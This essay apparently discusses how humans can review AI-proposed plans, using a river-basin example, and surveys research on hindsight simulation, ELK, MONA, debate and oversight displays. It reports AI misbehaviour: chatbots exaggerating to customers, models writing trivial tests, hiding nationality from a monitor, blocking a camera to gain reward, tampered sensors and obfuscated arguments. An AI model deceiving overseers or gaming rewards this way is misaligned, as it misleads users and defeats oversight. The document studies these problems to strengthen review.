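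People still feel that the principle tells them what to do, and Sunstein argues that this is partly because they notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, and they tend to think of nature as benign. A reviewer might therefore see salt in the wells as damage done by the plan and drowned villages as ordinary misfortune. The organisers can correct for this by describing the next 40 years without the plan in as much detail as the 40 years with it.

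A defender of precaution can reasonably reply that many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and that Sunstein's argument about risk does not show they are mistaken. Someone who holds this view can set L higher than the number of victims alone would suggest. But L has to be a definite number, because a reviewer who treats it as infinite will reject every plan with any chance of disaster.

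The other reply is that people reasonably accept a worse average outcome to avoid ruin. Sunstein gives the choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980. The average loss from the gamble is slightly smaller, at $19.80, but most people would take the certain loss. A region may manage without many improvements to its harvests but be unable to recover from losing its groundwater. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein accepts that special precautions against the worst cases make sense when an outcome could be catastrophic. This is also a reason to raise L, but L still has to be compared with C.

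### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

The cost model treats a veto as final, but people can still approve a vetoed plan later. If they approve it now and it puts salt in the groundwater, they may be unable to undo the damage. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* compares extra caution in such cases to buying an option. An investor may pay for the right to decide later, and regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should likewise accept some loss now to keep the ability to prevent it.

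The harm a false alarm does depends on what the delay interrupts. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had AI supervisors watch other AI agents handle refunds and stock for a simulated online shop. A supervisor could replace one irreversible action in each run. The five supervisors each intervened in between 1 and 8 of 25 runs that would have gone well. These interventions did almost no damage because the agents usually finished the job anyway. Where false alarms do so little harm, a very low threshold for intervening makes sense.

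People could die if the river plan is delayed. Suppose that floods kill 200 people a year and the plan would end them at once, but that it might also make the wells salty, which would eventually kill 50,000. Rejecting the plan would lead to 8,000 flood deaths over 40 years. The expected number of deaths from approving it is 50,000 multiplied by the chance that the wells turn salty, so rejection is better only if that chance is above 16 per cent.

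If one plan in 100 is harmful, a single veto from one of Yan's reviewers raises the chance of harm to about 9 per cent. Approving the plan would then lead to 4,500 deaths on average, fewer than rejecting it for good. In the model, C is 8,000 and L is 42,000, which excludes the 8,000 people who would have died in floods anyway. The ratio of L to C is about 5, too low for this reviewer's veto to be worth obeying.

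Delaying the plan can be better than either approving or rejecting it now. Suppose engineers can find out in two years, by drilling test wells, whether the salt will reach the drinking water. Floods kill 400 people during the delay. There is a 9 per cent chance that the engineers find the salt will reach the water, in which case the basin drops the plan and floods kill another 7,600 people over the remaining 38 years. The expected death toll is about 1,080. Even if the wells failed to reveal the danger half the time, the expected toll would be about 3,000, still well below the 4,500 expected from going ahead immediately.

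With these figures and a reliable answer, the inquiry should take no more than about 21 years, because a longer one would lead to more deaths than approving the plan at once. Sunstein (2010) argues in *Irreversibility* that the word "irreversible" needs careful use because every loss is irreversible in some sense. That includes the deaths of people who drown during the inquiry. A two-year delay in which nobody drills a well would lead to the same 400 deaths and leave the chance of disaster at 9 per cent.

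## Showing reviewers the consequences before they decide

A preview is a simulation of what would happen if people carried out a plan, shown to reviewers before they give a verdict. Reviewers can then react to a future in which 2 million people have no drinking water, instead of having to predict it. Drilling test wells takes two years and answers only the question somebody thought to ask, while a preview can cover much more of the plan in a few hours.

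Previewing a plan's consequences shifts the job of predicting them from the reviewers to a simulator. The verdict then depends on whether the simulator is right, which scenes the reviewers see, and whether the harm is visible in those scenes.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person rates an answer straight after reading it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. But the rating depends on what the person expects to happen next, and the answer itself can change that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the rater a simulated outcome first, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They distinguish two ways to value a conversation:

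- The foresight value is the average benefit to the person over the outcomes that the person expects.
- The hindsight value is the average benefit over the outcomes that a separate simulator, the world model, produces.

The main test is a shopping task. Buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. More expensive suitable products score less than 1.

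Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. A chatbot exaggerates, and the customer becomes 90 per cent sure that the cheapest one will do. If buying a suitable television scores 1 and buying an unsuitable one scores −1, the foresight value of that conversation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing and scores 0, so ratings based on foresight reward the exaggeration. With an accurate simulator, the hindsight value of the exaggeration is −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

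Honesty can score higher than exaggeration even when the simulator is inaccurate. If the simulator gets the resolution wrong one time in five, the exaggeration scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, which is still below the 0 for honesty. The chatbot can make a customer more optimistic, but it can't change the simulator's error rate, because the conversation isn't part of the simulator's input. The simulator's errors therefore give the chatbot no reason to mislead anyone.

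Reviewers who see simulated consequences can still reward bad recommendations if the simulator is wrong. If it wrongly gave every television of one brand 8K resolution, training would favour recommending that brand. An AI that searches through many plans could likewise settle on one that the simulator overrates.

### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues first trained chatbots with another AI model playing both the customer and the simulator. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true benefit to its customers averaged −0.71. Training with hindsight simulation lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, the benefit was still 0.12.

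They then recruited 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight simulation. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The regret rate was based on these returns.

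| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Customers' first impressions of the chatbots were almost identical, although one chatbot left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Among those customers, first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they did. A panel that judged plans by the AI's explanation alone could similarly fail to recognize which plans would leave people worse off.

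However, the study tested a way to train chatbots, and nobody saw a preview before choosing. The shoppers also learned the true outcome rather than a simulated one. The study shows that seeing an outcome can change people's verdicts a great deal, but not how well reviewers would decide after seeing an imperfect simulation.

Hossain and colleagues came closer to that in the experiment where volunteers approved or stopped an AI agent's requests. Volunteers who saw the user's instructions and a log of the agent's steps stopped 68 per cent of the unsafe requests. Another group saw the same facts plus a sentence that combined them to state the consequence, for instance that the attached file was built from raw invoice data and would now go to the auditor. This group stopped 76 per cent of the unsafe requests and 14 per cent of the legitimate ones, compared with 13 per cent of legitimate requests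 in the log-only group. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.6 to 1.8, so the sentence seems to have done more than make people suspicious. This group also decided about five seconds faster.

With 20 people in each group, chance could explain the difference. After adjustment, the estimated drop in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Where the danger depended on a chain of several steps, as the harm in the river plan does, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

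Reviewers also have to trust the summary of consequences. In a separate test, the program meant to find the consequences detected 89 per cent of the violations. If reviewers caught nothing that the program missed, they would stop about 0.89 × 0.76, or 68 per cent, of unsafe requests, which is no better than with the log. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each statement to the evidence behind it, marking any gaps, and testing whether reviewers notice when a summary is wrong.

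### From a television to a river basin

Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, and a buyer who chooses badly bears the cost and can return it. The river plan, however, involves 3,000 changes that would affect 20 million people, most of whom will never see the preview, and the changes to the basin can't be undone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complex causes and effects over a long period.

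Their theory gives some guidance on how far ahead a preview should look. They assume that people give each period γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. If a preview stops after N periods, the error in the estimated difference between two courses of action is then at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference. If people give each year 3 per cent less weight than the last, γ is 0.97, and the error is at most 53 per cent of the largest possible difference for a 20-year preview, 29 per cent for 40 years and 5 per cent for 100 years.

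For someone who thinks a child's thirst matters as much in year 30 as today, γ is 1, and the formula gives no reassurance however long the preview is. The organisers should run the simulation until salt and anything else that builds up have levelled off, even if this takes them well past the plan's last year.

The protection against misleading people is also weaker here. The shopping simulator needs only the customer's purchase as input, so everything the chatbot said can be left out. A river simulator can run without the AI's explanation of its plan, but it needs all 3,000 changes as input. The AI can therefore still bias the preview through the design of the plan, though not through persuasive language.

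Simulating a society is much harder than checking a product. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well eleven language models could predict the effects of changes in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight over hundreds of turns. They saved games partway through, changed one thing, such as a treasury or the frequency of disasters, and continued the game with and without the change. The models predicted the effects after reading reports on the game. Their score was 1 minus the total error divided by the total size of the real effects, so a perfect forecaster would score 1 and one that always predicted no effect would score 0.

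All eleven models scored below 0 when given reports on every civilisation, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but misjudged its size. Between 17 and 35 per cent of their predictions in the right direction were more than double the actual effect. They also changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo edit, which should have had little or no effect, as after a real edit.

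Chance events in the game would limit even a forecaster with complete information to about 0.39, so the models were closer to the best possible score than it may seem. Good information about the rules helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 alone but 0.13 with tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with regularities from 447 other game worlds. A basin simulator can similarly use tested equations for water and salt, and use a language model only for people's behaviour.

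A superhuman AI should predict much better than these models, but the organisers still need to check whether it does. They can make placebo edits to the plan, such as renaming the dams or adding a repainting of the water authority's offices in year 3. These edits should not change the harvests predicted for year 30. If the preview changes a lot, it depends on the text of the plan rather than on the plan's effects.

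Believable details are poor evidence that a simulation is accurate. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns of simulated societies whose members talk and act convincingly while the causes and effects are wrong. It suggests measuring how well people's plausibility ratings separate causally valid simulations from invalid ones. It also hypothesizes that subject experts who do not build simulations are especially easy to fool. A dam operator on the panel, for example, might fail to ask about the groundwater because the simulated dam operators seem so lifelike.

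One of its remedies is a fixed ledger that checks whether each simulated transaction is possible before the simulation records it. In the basin, the ledger would track every tonne of water and salt. It would reject a scene in which farmers irrigate from an empty reservoir, and it would show 400,000 tonnes of salt accumulating in the ground each year, even if the simulation portrayed the farmers as cheerful.

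Reviewers also have to know what to ask a simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that AI agents did worse when they had to consult a world model before acting. On questions about images, simulations were more likely to distract than to help unless the agents asked for them precisely. People may handle a simulator better than those agents, but a panel that can ask for any scene from a 40-year simulation still needs a method for choosing which scenes to view.

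### Who chooses the scenes

Katja Grace, who led the online reading group on *Superintelligence*, objects that an AI that has failed to learn people's values can't pick out the scenes they would dislike. Random selection, as with Bostrom's biographies, avoids this problem.

A program could also compare each simulated inhabitant's life with and without the plan and list the lives that change most in income, health, home or source of water. People whose wells run dry would be at the top of the list, even if nobody had specified that dry wells are bad. The program would miss changes in anything the simulator does not record, such as trust between neighbours.

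Reviewers can also ask for scenes. A farmer on the panel may want to see a particular village in a drought year, for reasons that neither the AI nor the organisers would have thought of. Such requests draw on the knowledge the farmer was chosen for, but they rarely reveal a harm that nobody on the panel can imagine, so reviewers should see the requested scenes in addition to the random ones.

Grace also points out that human review is feasible only where there is plenty of human labour for each AI. The labour a preview needs depends on how rare the harm is.

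### How many scenes to show

Each scene is one year in the life of one inhabitant. If the population stays at 20 million, the 40 years of the river plan contain 800 million scenes. Two million people lack drinking water for the last 15 years, which makes 30 million scenes, or 3.75 per cent of the total.

The probability that 20 random scenes all miss the harm is 0.9625²⁰, or 47 per cent, so a reviewer who watched 20 scenes and saw nothing wrong would have learned little. The preview needs 79 scenes to have a 95 per cent chance of including the harm.

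| How the organisers pick scenes | Chance that one scene contains the harm | Scenes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any inhabitant, years 1 to 20 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Any inhabitant, any of the 40 years | 3.75% | 79 |
| Any inhabitant, year 40 only | 10% | 29 |
| Any inhabitant, any year, for a rarer harm to one person-year in 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

Reviewing 79 scenes at three minutes each takes about four hours, but reviewing 3,000 takes 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Nine reviewers could divide them up and spend about 17 hours each, but then only one reviewer would have a chance to notice a problem in each scene.

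The first row shows the danger of stopping early. Every scene in a preview of the first 20 years would show fewer floods and better harvests, even if there were a million scenes. Looking only at the last year is an efficient way to find harms that persist, but it would miss a famine in year 12 that was over by year 15. The preview should therefore include scenes from every decade, with extra ones from the end of the plan and beyond.

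Spreading scenes across places helps reviewers see concentrated harms. Suppose the basin has 200 districts of equal size and a single district loses its water. Two hundred random scenes from the last year would have only a 63 per cent chance of including that district, while one scene from each district would be certain to include it.

These figures assume that the salt reaches the wells in every run of the simulator. Suppose it does so in only 41 per cent of runs, as when four links in a chain each hold with a probability of 80 per cent. A preview taken from a single run then has a 59 per cent chance of containing no salt, however many scenes it has. Taking each scene from a fresh run solves this, but a 95 per cent chance of showing the salt then requires 194 scenes instead of 79.

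Random scenes also contain misfortunes that the plan did not cause. If 8 people in 1,000 die each year, which is close to the world average, 79 scenes have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one death. A panel that vetoed a plan whenever it saw somebody die would stop almost half of good plans. Each scene should be paired with one showing the same person in the same year without the plan, so that reviewers can see what the plan changed.

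### When the picture looks fine and the reality does not

Reviewers can watch the right scene and still miss the harm. Salty water looks like fresh water, so a film of a family drawing water from its well in year 30 may look normal. If reviewers notice the harm in only half of the scenes that contain it, the number of scenes needed rises from 79 to 159.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study a more worrying version of this problem. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted video, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. But a video can look good even though somebody has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera, and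 people who see only the video approve those sequences too.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think having many independent ones is sensible. But they do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that guards it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the AI instead. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond that is no longer there, the AI must somewhere take the tampering into account. People could therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal calculations. For the basin, a reviewer could stop the film at the well and ask the reporter whether the family can drink the water.

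Training the reporter to answer truthfully is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can see what is going on but disagree when the video misleads them, which is when the answer matters most.

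Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose people supply 10,000 answers and get 200 of them wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 10,000, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,800, so training favours the human simulator. Without those mistakes, the two would score the same, so nobody could tell from the scores which one training had produced.

This limits what the organisers can learn by testing a reporter. They can add salt to small simulated basins, ask about the water, and reject any reporter that gets it wrong. A reporter that passes may still be a human simulator, since the organisers understood every basin in the test. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and they presented finding one as an open problem. A reporter could prove reliable in practice without such a guarantee, but reviewers should not treat its answer that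 the water is safe as a measurement.

Asking questions also can't reveal what the AI never worked out. If its model of the basin leaves out salt, even a direct translator will report that the family can drink the water, and every random scene will show the same. The organisers can guard against this only with information from elsewhere, for example by having hydrologists build a second simulator without seeing the first. If the two simulators give different results for the wells in year 30, reviewers should see both futures. Comparing them won't reveal the error if both leave out salt.

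### How vividness changes the verdict

A preview can be a page of text, a film or a virtual reality headset, and the format may affect what reviewers decide. In *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), people stood on a virtual footbridge and could push a large man into the path of a trolley to save five others. According to the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), 70 per cent of the 20 people in virtual reality pushed him. Of 20 others who read the story, 20 per cent judged pushing acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it. In a second study, the figures were 63 per cent in virtual reality and 10 per cent on paper. A gap of 50 percentage points is as large as the effect of wording in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

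The experiment changed the task as well as the medium, because the people in virtual reality had to act while the readers had to judge. Later studies of the footbridge also found more pushing in virtual reality, but the gap varied: 43 against 31 per cent in one study, and 53 against 18 per cent in another. Where people only had to throw a switch, most chose to save the five in either medium. A study of driving dilemmas varied the realism of the scene and the use of a headset separately, and found little effect from either.

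Researchers do not agree on why people push more often in virtual reality. One explanation is that seeing the five workers makes their deaths outweigh the wrongness of pushing. This fits a study in which people in virtual reality explained their choices by what would happen to others, while people who read the scenario more often mentioned consequences for themselves. But when another team made the sights and sounds of the workers' deaths more striking, choices did not change. Emotion has no consistent effect either. Pucci and Gagliardi describe one experiment in which people who were more aroused were less willing to sacrifice one person for five, and another in which they were more willing.

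A vivid preview may make reviewers more willing to sacrifice some people for others, so the organisers can't assume that it makes them more careful. In an experiment about interrogating a terrorist, participants learned that he was planning another attack. Those in virtual reality then turned to physical torture more often than those who read the scenario. Reviewers who watch a film of villagers drowning and then see a table of farmers who would have to sell their land could approve forced sales that they would reject after reading a written description.

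Choosing reviewers with experience of emergencies may not change a panel's decisions. Paramedics and fire commanders who faced the footbridge dilemma in virtual reality made the same choices as other people, although their hearts raced less and they felt less regret after pushing the person off the bridge.

Reviewers who watch a film of a plan's consequences don't necessarily judge the plan less accurately than those who read about them. A reader who has never been short of water may not grasp what a dry well means, and a film could correct that. To keep the presentation balanced, the organisers should show both futures in the same medium and at the same length, with as many scenes of the people who lose from the plan as of those who gain.

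The organisers can then use their practice plans to measure the effect of film. Half of the reviewers read a written preview of each plan and half watch a film of the same scenes. If the film raises the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate, it helps reviewers tell harmful plans from good ones. If both rates rise, the film may only have made reviewers quicker to object, and the organisers have to reset the threshold before using film to review a real plan.

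## Reviewing a plan in parts and as a whole

A preview shows reviewers a sample of a plan's effects. Reviewers can also check the plan itself through decomposition, in which somebody splits it into parts small enough for a person to judge one at a time and then combines the judgements. At ten minutes each, the 3,000 changes in the river plan would take 500 hours to review, or about 56 hours for each of nine reviewers. That is feasible, but the reviewers could correctly judge every change harmless by itself and still approve a plan whose combined changes would be disastrous.

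### Where decomposition comes from

Decomposition began as a way to train AI systems on tasks that nobody can evaluate directly, such as making economic policy. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of an AI, and combines their answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, so its copies can help with harder questions in the next round. It starts by answering at random, then learns to answer questions the person can answer unaided, and then moves on to harder ones.

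The method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems into parts, so the experiments could not show whether people can split real tasks.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, cut novels into passages and had versions of the language model GPT-3 summarise each passage, then summarise groups of summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. Reading it would have made every judgement more than 50 times as expensive. On 40 popular books from 2020, just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a mark that some human-written summaries also got. The model's average score was well below the average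 for human-written summaries. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any earlier step, because mistakes accumulated from step to step.

Splitting the text caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry that summaries could miss a main theme of a book, such as a resentment that builds up through details each too minor for a chapter summary. The people judging a summary of summaries would not notice the omission, because they compared it only with the summaries below it. Salt in the river plan could disappear unnoticed in the same way.

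People still need a 3,000-part plan split into sections to review it, even though AI models can now read an entire novel at once.

### Approving steps in advance

An AI can also propose a plan one step at a time and learn from what an overseer thinks of each step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method of this kind. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It changes what the AI learns to maximise at each step:

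- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the reward for this step + the expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: the reward for this step + the overseer's advance judgement of how useful the step will be

Ordinary training can teach an AI to take an early step because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if no overseer sees the connection. MONA trains each step without counting later rewards, so any foresight the training adds has to come from the overseer.

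Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments, giving both the same feedback. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of thorough tests.

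In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. Another model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the first model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text. It described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and the monitor rarely penalised this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

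In the third experiment, a simple grid game, an agent had to push one block into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected the block going in. With ordinary training, the agent put a block in front of the camera and scored twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block and stopped.

The loan experiment is the closest to a plan review. The discrimination depended on two steps together, rewriting the application and then deciding on it. Someone who read only the rewritten application would have seen a fair summary, and someone who checked only the decision would have found it consistent with that summary.

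MONA prevents such schemes by giving up strategies whose purpose the overseer cannot see, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA. They still expect it to allow better-than-human performance, since people can recognise some good steps they would not have thought of. But an AI trained this way would probably never propose much of what makes a superhuman plan valuable. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems in use at the time, because people could usually detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

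The method does not stop an AI from exploiting an overseer's mistake within a single step, for example by flattering the overseer. It also works only if approval does not depend on what actually happens next. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model would make, the hidden nationality came back. They therefore argue against rewarding an AI according to simulated outcomes, which is how Liang and colleagues train their chatbots. This argument applies to training and does not rule out showing a preview to people who are deciding on a finished plan.

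In the river basin, MONA would remove the AI's incentive to design change 40 to produce a benefit through change 2,000 in a way no overseer could foresee. It would not prevent a salt problem that nobody had thought of, because overseers who knew only about floods and harvests would still approve each new irrigation scheme in good faith.

### Harm that exists only in the total

Suppose the plan's 3,000 changes contribute equally to raising the salt that enters the basin's soil each year from 600,000 tonnes, which drainage can carry away, to 1 million tonnes. The salt may look dangerous to a reviewer who sees the whole plan but not to one who sees only a few changes.

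| What the reviewer sees | Extra salt per year | Share of the present amount |
|---|---|---|
| One change | 133 tonnes | 0.02% |
| A stage of 150 changes | 20,000 tonnes | 3% |
| The whole plan | 400,000 tonnes | 67% |

A reviewer who called 133 tonnes negligible would be right, and so would the reviewers of the other 2,999 changes. Reading their own parts more carefully would not help them, because the information they need is in the other parts.

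A plan can also be unfair as a whole even if each part seems fair. A charge of 1 per cent of a farm's income may be a reasonable price for flood protection, but if 30 changes each impose such a charge on the same farms, those farms lose 30 per cent of their income. The average charge across the basin could still look small, so somebody has to add up the effects on each household and district as well as on the whole basin.

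Adding up the separate effects of each change misses harms that arise only when changes are combined. One change might line a leaky canal to save water, while another moves a town's supply to wells beside it. Each is sensible alone, but the leak refills the wells. Checking every pair of changes for such conflicts would take decades. A faster method is to run a model of the basin once without any changes, once with each change alone and once with all of them, which takes 3,002 runs. If the separate effects on the town's wells add up to almost nothing but the full plan empties them, some of the changes interact. The organisers can then leave out half of the changes at a time to narrow down which ones. This method can find only interactions that the model includes.

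Reviewing a plan in parts also multiplies false alarms. If reviewers wrongly object to one good part in 1,000, and any objection stops the plan, a good plan with 3,000 parts has about a 5 per cent chance of approval (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). An objection to a part should therefore lead to a closer look at that part instead of stopping the whole plan. If the organisers drop the part, they have to recalculate the totals, because other parts may have relied on it.

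### Arguments in which no step looks wrong

If the AI also argues that the plan is safe, reviewers can split up that argument too. Researchers have studied this in debates, where two AIs defend opposite answers and a person judges. The debaters break a claim into smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can check. The researchers hoped that an honest debater would always lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument.

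In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious obstacle. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplified illustration uses a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, which nobody had found. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, so it must be prime. The honest debater can show by a standard test that the number is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false, but does not know enough about the factors to say which.

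A debater can make a flawed argument without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the main answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, assumes it, and repeats. After enough rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer has probably assumed several false claims and can use them to support almost anything. An AI that believes its plan is safe could make the same kind of mistake.

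Spot checks are little help when a single error can ruin an argument. If one step out of 3,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and needs to check 2,850 for a 95 per cent chance. If the argument fails only when at least 150 steps are wrong, about 60 checks give the judge a 95 per cent chance of finding one of them. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. They think many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of something but be unable to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step.

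*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs to work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial one. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly. The prover earns points when the estimator turns out to be wrong in the direction the prover named.

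Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks will be true nine times out of ten, as the estimator predicted, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

An estimator can use the same tactic against a long argument that is correct, so an honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*. The definition of stability uses a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. In an example from the paper, two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. Flaws would have to overturn a quarter of these positive studies to change the majority, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all 3,000 of its steps to be true, ρ is 3,000, and a 0.01 per cent doubt about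 each step can become a 30 per cent doubt about the conclusion.

The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is the safer mistake. The researchers corrected the main theorem of their proof in July 2026. The proof concerns the average over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict on any single question, such as whether to approve an irreversible plan.

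Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it. They leave open whether people can tell when evidence is independent. Three forecasts of safe drinking water can look like strong support even when they all use the same map of the aquifer, and one mistake in that map could make all three wrong.

In a comment on their post, Barnes praises the mathematics but says the method does not solve the examples from 2020. Barnes had wanted a way to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and this method can reject both. How much that matters depends on the consequences of a rejection. Rejecting an unstable argument for planting a new crop everywhere at once does little harm, because farmers can plant it in stages instead. But if reviewers rejected every unstable argument for flood protection,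 people could die, and the honest case for a plan with 3,000 interlocking changes may well be unstable.

Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can learn prover-estimator debate well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (up to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long texts. The estimators did not improve steadily, and the provers' smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of the method, and the models were far weaker than today's best. But reviewers of a plan should check that the smaller claims support the main one, because they can approve every part of a safety argument even when the parts together do not show that the plan is safe.

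### What a clearer display changes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better layout makes it easier to find errors in a long list of steps. In each of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of an AI agent that answers questions by browsing the web.

The first study used the agent's ordinary display, a long log of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent guessed the price for a child, and only three of the participants noticed.

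The second study compared summaries of the log. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

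For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the log and compared the result with the ordinary display.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in correct verdicts is 2 out of 48, which could easily be chance. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and accepted two more right answers with the new one. The new display made people faster and more confident, including when they were wrong, but it did not help them catch more errors.

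The green ticks beside the requirements may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even if the agent wrongly reported it as met. People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should. The study had only 12 participants, so a better display might still help. But the results suggest that organisers should measure a display's effect on hit rates before relying on it, and that a long column of approved parts could make reviewers too sure of the whole plan.

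### A procedure for parts and totals

Organisers can combine the two kinds of review in six steps.

1. Before anyone splits the plan, list what people depend on, such as drinking water, income and land. Set a limit on the total change in each, for the basin, for every district and for every household.
2. Have two teams split the plan independently, for example one by place and the other by what moves through the basin, such as water, salt and money. Neither should start from a split that the AI supplied.
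3. Ask reviewers to judge each part, together with a statement of what it is for. They should look mainly for wrongs that a part can contain by itself, such as a lie to farmers.
4. Have a program add up the parts, run the whole plan in the basin model and compare both results with the limits.
5. Show the totals to different reviewers, without telling them how many parts passed. Ask them also whether the plan would be acceptable if every part were. Barnes and Christiano added a similar question to their debates, because a debater can mislead a judge with claims that are all true.
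6. Carry out the plan in stages and add each stage to everything already approved.

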